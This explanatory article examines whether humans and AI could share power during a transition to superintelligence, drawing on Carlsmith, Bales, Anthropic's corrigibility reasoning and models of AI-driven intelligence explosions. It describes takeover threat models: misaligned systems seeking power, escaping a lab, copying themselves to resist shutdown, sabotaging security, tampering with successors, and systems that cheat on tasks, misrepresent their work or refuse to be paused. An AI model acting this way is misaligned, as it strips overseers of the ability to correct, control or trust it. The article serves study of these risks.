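# Whether humans and AI could share power during a transition to superintelligence

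## What sharing power with AI would mean

Sharing power between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) means that people and AI systems each keep enough power that neither can simply overrule the other. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of a possible period of rough parity, when AI systems and humans would have comparable overall ability to get their way. In a country during that period, AI systems might do most of the scientific research, manage much of the economy and operate many of the defences, while people own the chips the systems run on, make the laws and can switch the machines off. If people switched them off, they would immediately lose their research, logistics and air defence. Without people, the AI systems would have nobody to build and maintain their hardware. It is an open question whether the two could share power on those terms, and whether the terms would last once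 the AI systems became far more capable than people.

### The terms

Power has a broad meaning in this debate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) defines power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money, computing hardware, weapons, information and legal authority all qualify. On this definition, almost any agent with a goal has some reason to want more power.

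Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Carlsmith's worry begins with less capable systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power today (research, hacking, persuasion, military strategy), make and carry out plans, and have a realistic picture of what more power would do for them. The question of sharing power could therefore arise well before superintelligence does.

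Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what the humans concerned want. A misaligned system can work properly while pursuing something its designers did not intend. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile that chases the wrong target, rather than a nuclear plant that melts down. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans cannot correct or stop them. In a later essay, Carlsmith reserves that phrase for the extreme case, where such systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. He notes that they might instead come to control only some fraction of civilisation, which he does not count as a full loss of control. Much of what people call sharing power with AI would involve this kind of partial control.

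### Delegation, grant and toleration

People use "sharing power" to describe very different situations. It can mean delegation, where humans hand tasks to AI systems and can take them back; a grant, where humans choose to give AI systems a lasting say; or toleration, where AI systems hold power that humans never agreed to and cannot remove.

Delegation is the familiar case of sharing power. Power is delegated if the person who handed it over would get it back on request. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a dictator puts an AI general in command of the army, and the general invades a neighbour because the dictator wanted that. This is terrible, but the AI has not gone rogue. It would go rogue if it refused to return the army when the dictator asked.

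The AI company Anthropic has written this condition into the document that describes the character it wants for its model Claude. The company asks Claude not to undermine the ability of its legitimate overseers to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly, and may decline to take part in projects it finds abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape in order to get its way. Anthropic's reasoning runs through four cases. If the model has good values and accepts correction, the world loses very little. If it has bad values and accepts correction, people can still avert the disaster. If it has good values and resists correction, things may go well, but by luck. Bad values with resistance could be catastrophic. As long as nobody can verify which values a model has, accepting correction is cheap insurance. (The document records what the company hopes for. How far the model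 behaves that way is an empirical matter.)

Anthropic does not treat full obedience as safe either, since a fully obedient AI is only as good as whoever controls it. Delegation may therefore be less cautious than it looks, because it leaves power with humans but possibly with very few of them. Anthropic describes the present arrangement as a stage and intends to give the model more autonomy as trust grows, so delegation could gradually become a grant.

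By the strict definition, delegation is not sharing power, because humans can still overrule the AI. But without anyone deciding on it, humans could gradually lose the practical ability to take a task back while keeping the formal right to do so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes one way this could happen. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams are faster and cheaper, but their output expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, economically and culturally important work would drift away from human values. As the systems at the centre of society came to need people less, people would also have fewer ways to influence them. The paper presents this as a conjecture, but it is a reason to examine how hard it would be to revoke a delegation in practice, as well as whether the contract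 allows it.

Unlike delegation, a grant of power is meant to last. Carlsmith's later essay mentions two reasons for handing over power: it can be useful, as when a firm makes an AI its chief executive, and AI systems might have moral claims of their own. He does not count voluntary transfers as loss of control, provided that nobody manipulated or coerced the humans, but he thinks they raise the stakes of a later failure. An AI system can sabotage a laboratory's computer security far more easily if it already does most of the security work, and can coerce people more easily if it already runs the police. At one end of his spectrum of possibilities, a system with almost no granted power escapes from a locked-down laboratory and takes over. At the other, AI systems turn against humans only after humans have voluntarily let them run the companies, the governments, the courts and the armed forces.

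### Compromise when correction fails

Carlsmith's 2021 report discusses toleration, under the heading of sharing power, late in a six-step argument. The argument is that by 2070 (1) people will be able to build the capable, planning, strategically aware systems described above; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation. Carlsmith gave the fifth step a 40% chance if the first four hold, and put the chance of all six steps holding at about 5%. In May 2022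 he raised that second estimate to more than 10%.

The process could stop between steps 4 and 5. Carlsmith mostly assumes that humans will refuse to let AI systems keep any power they gained by misaligned behaviour, but he allows for exceptions, especially in a world with many powerful AI systems. Humans might be unable to correct a system, or unwilling to accept the consequences of correcting it. A system might have made so many copies of itself that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Or it might control weapons powerful enough to make continued conflict disastrous. Humans might then compromise with the system, or confine its influence to a limited domain, and so keep part of their power.

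He calls a situation that has reached this point "quite dire" and doubts that it would be stable. He argues that if the systems have sufficiently long-term goals and have already sought power in ways that humans could not correct, they will probably have incentives to go on increasing their power, and their continued presence in the world will keep giving them opportunities to do so.

This argument is a reason for doubt but far from a proof, since Carlsmith says he will not analyse such scenarios in depth. It also concerns AI systems that humans merely tolerate, which tend to be those whose goals conflict with human ones and which have proved impossible to dislodge. An AI system that had never sought power against its designers' wishes would not give the same grounds for suspicion, so extending the doubt to power that humans grant would require further argument. The doubt also depends on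 the system having long-term goals, because one that wanted something limited might stop once it had it.

Other parts of the same report offer some support for a stalemate. Carlsmith expects a future world to have much better tools for detecting and containing bad AI behaviour, including AI systems that behave as intended. Misaligned systems might also have to contend with one another. But he warns against taking much comfort from a balance among AI systems, since chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

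He takes quite a different view of humans granting power to AI. In discussing whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, he allows that humanity might eventually be right to share power with AI systems, especially conscious ones that cooperate, provided humans choose this deliberately and understand what they are doing and why. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the systems they build, but he wants to avoid losing control of them before people understand the options well enough to choose. The later essay adds a practical difficulty. AI systems may soon make choices, even on people's behalf, that people struggle to follow, and a choice that nobody understands would hardly meet his condition. He therefore hopes for an intermediate stage before any fuller hand-off, in which humans still try to understand and shape their situation with the help of capable and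 honest AI assistants.

### When AI's gain is humanity's loss

All of this assumes some connection between the power AI systems gain and the power humans lose. If the total amount of power were fixed, humans would lose whatever power they gave to AI. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examines the assumption in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and that their goals will not include human flourishing, and asks whether it follows that humans will lose their power.

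It does not follow directly, because "power" covers two things. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. When one party has illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other is disempowered by definition. Power-to works differently. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so can do more, but the patients can do more too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal, is an argument about power-to. Anyone who moves straight from there to human disempowerment has switched meanings halfway. (Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" here, since it would require showing that the gains and losses are the same sort of thing and that one can add them up.)

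Two less direct arguments lead to the same conclusion. AI systems might gain power-to by taking things that humans need. A new mining technique can increase everyone's supply of metal, but theft or buying up scarce land leaves less for others. AI systems might also use their power-to to get power over humans, either to direct human labour or to stop humans from threatening them. Bales thinks whether they would seek such power depends a good deal on the scope of their goals. A trading system built to advise on one trade in the next minute has no use for controlling a civilisation, but one built to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might have.

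Bales also distinguishes two losses, either of which can occur without the other. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of some minimal concern for humans, or because humans have weapons that would survive a first strike. This looks like shared power on Earth, but humans have no say in the rest of the galaxy. Bales regards humanity in this case as largely disenfranchised, though he leaves somewhat open whether "disempowered" is the right word for people who can still run a flourishing society.

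The distinction matters for the definition at the start because the ability to overrule the other side is a form of power-over. An economy run by AI could make every human richer and healthier and still leave them all unable to refuse anything. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores AI systems that would aim to increase human power, understood as people's capability to attain a wide variety of goals. It suggests that a power-seeking robot may be no problem if human power rises along with its own. Yet the possible side effects it lists include a wider gap in power between individual humans and AI systems, and systems that sometimes refuse to be paused, so people could become better able to attain their goals and still lose their veto.

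Bales adds two caveats to the case for expecting AI domination. He argues that AI systems have a motive to control humans only within a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Below it they cannot overpower humans, and above it they have little to gain from human labour or fear from human anger. Humans may still not be safe above the zone, because AI systems would also have lost a reason to avoid harming them. If abilities rise fairly continuously, AI systems should pass through the zone at some point. But Bales also allows that the zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control humans might already have no use for them.

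The other caveat is that force may not be the best way to get what humans have. Humans could retaliate with AI systems of their own. Trade might secure human labour at lower risk and give both sides more to lose from conflict. If there were several powerful AI systems, humans could ally with some against others. But Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two nations lowers the risk of war, while trade among many can raise it, because each depends less on peace with any one of the others. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems turn out to be vastly more capable than humans and to have unbounded goals. But he finds the arguments for expecting such systems speculative, and he considers the matter unsettled, though he leans towards scepticism.

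### Two claims about rough parity

Whether humans and AI systems could share power, and for how long, depends heavily on two claims about the period of rough parity. The first is that the period would be brief, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress, and humans would lose leverage as AI systems came to need and fear them less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a formal model on this assumption about leverage. A short period would leave little time for the informed choice that Carlsmith asks for. The second claim is that rough parity links misuse to loss of control. People who want to seize power would need capable AI systems, and AI systems that seek power would still need people, so each has a reason to help the other. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk drawing on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) calls a group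 of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately a misaligned coalition. He argues that outsiders can mostly deal with such a group in the same way whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, even if nobody knows which.

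## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

The expectation that rough parity would be brief goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in which machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The term now means that AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research, so that years of progress happen in months or less.

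Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises show that the machine could design a better successor, but they don't show how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a more capable machine might still make slower progress than its predecessor did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that progress would not have to accelerate even if AI did all AI research. Most of the later work is about whether AI systems would get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

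The later work also starts with a less capable machine. Good's machine outperforms people at everything, but an AI company would only need systems that could replace its own research staff. Such systems could speed up their own progress while still being poor at diplomacy or running a factory.

### Once round the loop

AI systems can improve AI software by writing code and running experiments. Software here means everything about an AI system except its hardware: its architecture, training method, data and the tools around it. If an improvement halves the computing power (compute) needed to run a system of a given ability, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips and put them all to work on research. If the improvement raises ability instead, the company gets better researchers. Either way, the next round of research starts with a stronger workforce, without any new chips.

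That workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. The paper divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems used on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

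The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation to run than today's systems, which may be wrong at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers early systems that need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computation needed should fall as the software improves. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two.

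An explosion in Good's sense requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster. Such a jump in speed would happen only once, when AI takes over the work, and would not be enough by itself, because progress could then settle at the new speed or slow down as the easy discoveries ran out.

### Three loops

AI could speed up its own progress by improving chips and chip production as well as software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that companies use to build the next AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design and research work of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

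| Loop | What holds up each turn | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new system: about 3 months, less for fine-tuning | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and printing chips: many months | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about a hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

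Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough, and their odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything that robots need, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots adds to that growth. The software loop has no such guarantee, but it runs fastest, and AI companies will probably automate it first because the work is digital and they can learn from their own staff's workflows. If it stops accelerating, the other two could still produce a later, more gradual explosion.

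Which feedback loop drives progress also affects who would hold power. A software explosion would probably start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that needed better chips would also involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed many new factories would favour places with a strong industrial base, such as China. The software explosion, which would be the fastest, would therefore need the cooperation of the fewest people, though AI systems would still depend on human-run factories for new hardware.

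### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. At first the available chips can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. The discoveries in two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

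If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so even an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the workforce also doubles each time. Progress therefore speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

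A single number, r, expresses this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research so far) doubles once. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If the number of researchers also doubles each time, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings slow down when r is below 1 and speed up when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take the following times.

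| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 5 days |

Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time from eight years to two, so a modest error in r changes the result a great deal. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson assume r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, and they still get about a thirtyfold improvement in the first year. During that year, AI would already be able to do all AI research.

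### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems has been about 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer scientists in the United States has grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this estimate. They put more weight on an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch, which gives a central value of 1.4 and a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central values in other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

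Eth and Davidson then adjust for factors these figures omit. Efficiency gains from fine-tuning and other work after the main training might double r, and gains in ability might double it again, which raises their best guess to roughly 1 to 4. But the data all come from years when researchers' compute was growing, and holding hardware fixed lowers the guess to roughly 0.5 to 2. The adjustments are as large as r itself, and the final range includes values above and below 1. This is reason to take a software explosion seriously and fits the even odds in the table of loops, but it does not make an explosion the expected outcome.

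The more recent figures cited by Chan and colleagues come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. If the averages are correct, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

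That calculation depends on more than r. It uses an average under which doubling the number of researchers makes discovery about 2.6 times as fast, although the same paper lists duplicated effort as one reason to expect less from extra researchers. If discovery grew only in proportion to the workforce, with r unchanged, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump when AI takes over the whole workforce, which would shorten the wait.

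It is unclear whether the remaining error makes the estimates of r too high or too low. Some improvements, such as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), help only at large scale, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from growing compute. That would make the estimates too high. They could be too low if an extremely able researcher can achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot, because the estimates treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers. They also measure research effort by the number of people who publish in a field, which may miss contributions from neighbouring fields.

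### Linked sectors and the time each turn takes

Models that consider software research alone, with a fixed stock of chips, may understate how much AI progress speeds itself up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could.

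In a hypothetical example with two sectors, a 1% rise in a sector's own technology raises its rate of discovery by 0.8%, so growth in either sector alone would slow down. A 1% rise in the other sector's technology adds 0.3%. When both technologies rise by 1%, the rate of discovery in each sector rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

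These models must break down before the date when they predict infinite progress, so the useful question is how far reality would follow the curve before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such models reach infinity too easily because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality, somebody has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

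If each trip around the research loop takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve trips in a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total stays finite. Growth can still outrun any exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote, meaning a date by which it would become infinite. For that to happen, the trips must shorten towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Trips of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would be fast enough, because they never add up to more than two years, but trips of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit. The gains per trip can be small and even shrink, provided that their sum grows without limit.

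The five-day doublings in the table above don't require companies to train a new system every five days, because one generation can include several doublings. A three-month generation that improved software a millionfold would contain about twenty, or roughly one every five days. But if each generation brings only a modest gain, the last rows of the table depend on training times shorter than anyone knows how to achieve.

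Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it quite plausible that progress would speed up from a human-speed exponential to a much faster machine-speed one, stay there for a while, and then level off as it neared some limit. This doesn't reassure him, because even if automation made everything ten times faster with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. People trying to negotiate a division of power might find that as hard to cope with as a true explosion.

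His analysis also implies that a few months of measurements, good or bad, are only weak evidence of whether growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. That depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course.

### What could slow the loop down

Experiments need compute as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 10% of its research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other training that never went directly into a product. If millions of AI researchers had to share the same chips, they would have to wait to test most of their ideas.

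Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, any researcher with one could run experiments at that scale. AIs doing the research could also catch bugs before a run, stop hopeless runs early, and learn more from small trials. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

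The reply works only if useful experiments can stay the same size as the leading systems grow. Suppose new software makes every training run twice as efficient, and the company uses it to train a system effectively twice as large. If it must also test its ideas on systems twice as large, it can run no more experiments than before. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available imply that a software explosion could not happen if experiments had to grow in this way. Whether they do is unknown, and an attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how far research labour can substitute for compute was inconclusive. This is probably the most important uncertainty about the software loop, because a need for larger experiments could stop an explosion even if r were well above 1 in the historical data.

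Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary stages, only one of which AI can improve. If each stage uses half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for the improvable stage would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other stage. They call the result a growth spurt. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

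Davidson and colleagues answer that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI learns the remaining tasks fast enough. Their result comes from a model, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to show which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow down the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a program run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

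Training time could matter for the same reason as generation time, since a leading system can take three months or more to train. If researchers made training thirty times more efficient, they could use part of the gain to make the next run three times shorter and the rest to train a system that is effectively ten times larger. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last. Companies could also keep improving a system they had already trained. Eth and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, though they acknowledge that these workarounds may fail.

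AI progress may accelerate unevenly because useful training data is easier to get in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed, so they depend less on human examples. Feedback is slower and noisier in biology and many other fields. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce economic value. AI needs only the narrow ability to speed up its own progress, so it could improve rapidly at AI research and much more slowly at other work. This would not directly give AI systems power, because running a company or winning a war takes broad abilities, and they might still lack some of these even after far surpassing human AI researchers.

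### How far automation has gone

AI now does a good deal of AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper, says that in September OpenAI reported systems that routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

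People interpret such facts differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts observers who see the beginnings of Good's loop with others who compare AI research tools to spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which made people faster without taking over their work. A count of AI-written code can't settle the disagreement, because it measures how much of the code AI writes, not how much faster the research goes. The 26% figure is stronger evidence against the spreadsheet comparison, because a spreadsheet can't run a research project on its own. But humans are more closely involved in the other three quarters or so of the work, and the company measured the figure itself.

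Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop directly by multiplying three numbers: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI ability, and how strongly AI ability responds to better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI performance, on which multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Using the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which gives the loop roughly 60% of the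 strength it would need.

The paper describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the weakest input is the reported speed-up. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's document on one of its models gave a figure of about 4. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the first number is below 1 and the threshold is above 15% per point. But the paper also finds that the gain per point has been rising. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, but it gives little indication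 of how soon one might.

Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They call this extrapolation tentative, and claim only that a path to a software explosion is coherent and consistent with the evidence, not that an explosion is likely. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, who agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when that might happen and how to govern it. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe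 and urgent risks from AI.

Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson is an author of the analysis of r, the account of the three loops, the network model and the September 2026 paper, and they all draw on much the same small set of historical estimates. Cunningham and his colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, because those figures would do more to settle the question than another model.

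Even a modest acceleration would weaken the position of human researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, as AI takes over more of the research, people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems, and a misaligned system could tamper with the development of its successors. Human researchers would then have less say over the next generation of AI well before that generation could do without people to make its chips, run its power stations or serve as soldiers.

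## Whether humans and AI would be evenly matched for a time, and for how long

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet in November 2026 AI systems still could not design a test of AI that METR's staff found useful. Whether AI has matched humans therefore depends on the ability being compared. The relevant one for sharing power is each side's overall ability to get its way. Skill at particular tasks and the total amount of thinking each side can do both contribute to that ability, but AI could match humans in either respect years before or after matching them in power.

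### Skill, total labour and power

AI's skill is uneven even within a single job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's coding agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Since AI has gained most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, AI may match human skill one task at a time, over decades.

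In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure the total research done by AI systems as the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. They define "AI-human cognitive parity" as the point where AI systems can together do almost all the research-relevant thinking that humans can, which they think is likely within two decades and possible within a few years. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI researchers that the same chips could run was growing about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running AI was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these made AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grew about 4%. For the decade after parity, they give a conservative case in which AI effort grows fivefold a year, with no larger training runs and no self-sustaining software loop, and an aggressive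 case in which it continues to grow 25-fold.

Companies can copy a trained AI system, so AI could exceed humans in total labour almost as soon as it exceeds them in skill. The world has roughly ten million working researchers. If OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million, as Chan and colleagues estimate, its AI researchers would outnumber all the human ones as soon as they could do the whole job. Before then, comparing totals can mislead, because a million AI assistants that can't choose a good research question can't replace a scientist who can.

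Power also depends on factories, energy, weapons and legal authority. People own the power stations, command the armies and hold every public office, so AI systems could do most of the world's thinking and still be unable to overrule anyone. But an AI system that controlled an electricity grid might extract concessions long before AI did most of the world's research.

### How long the window would last

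If AI's strength relative to humans doubles at a steady rate, the period of rough parity lasts for the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between its start and end. Going from half of human strength to twice human strength takes two doublings. Going from a tenth to ten times human strength, a hundredfold rise, takes about 6.6.

| Doubling time | From half to twice human strength | From a tenth to ten times |
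|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 80 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 7 months |

Which column to use depends on how large an advantage one side needs to overrule the other, and nobody knows that. A party twice as strong as its opponent might still expect to lose too much in a fight, so the period could last longer than the first column shows.

On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, AI research effort would double every 2.6 months in the aggressive case and about every five months in the conservative one. It would go from half to twice the human total in about five months in the first case and ten in the second. But AI's power might grow more slowly than its research effort. If power grew only with the square root of effort, each doubling of power would take four times the effort, and going from half to twice human power would take twice as long, about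 ten or 20 months.

A steady doubling time is an assumption. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. AI would then go from a tenth as strong as humans to ten times as strong in about 14 months instead of 27. Humans would be the stronger party for nearly ten of those months and might see no need to negotiate during them. Once the two sides were equal, less than four months would remain before AI was ten times as strong.

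The sum also treats humans and AI as two separate sides. Tools that people can still direct belong on the human side, so human strength would rise along with AI's. If AI systems that accept correction improved as fast as those that did not, the ratio of human to AI strength might hardly change. The largest omission is a measure of strength, which nobody has.

### Task length as a stand-in for strength

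METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a running measure of how AI compares with humans. METR estimates how long skilled people need to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a given AI system succeeds on half of its attempts. METR (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about six and a half months, though since 2024 it has been closer to three or four months. If doubling the horizon meant doubling AI's strength, AI would go from half to twice human strength in two doublings, which would take about six to thirteen months.

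But even in software, doublings of the horizon do not all require the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises.

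The horizons of the best systems are also very uncertain. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed, rather than measured, how long many of them take humans.

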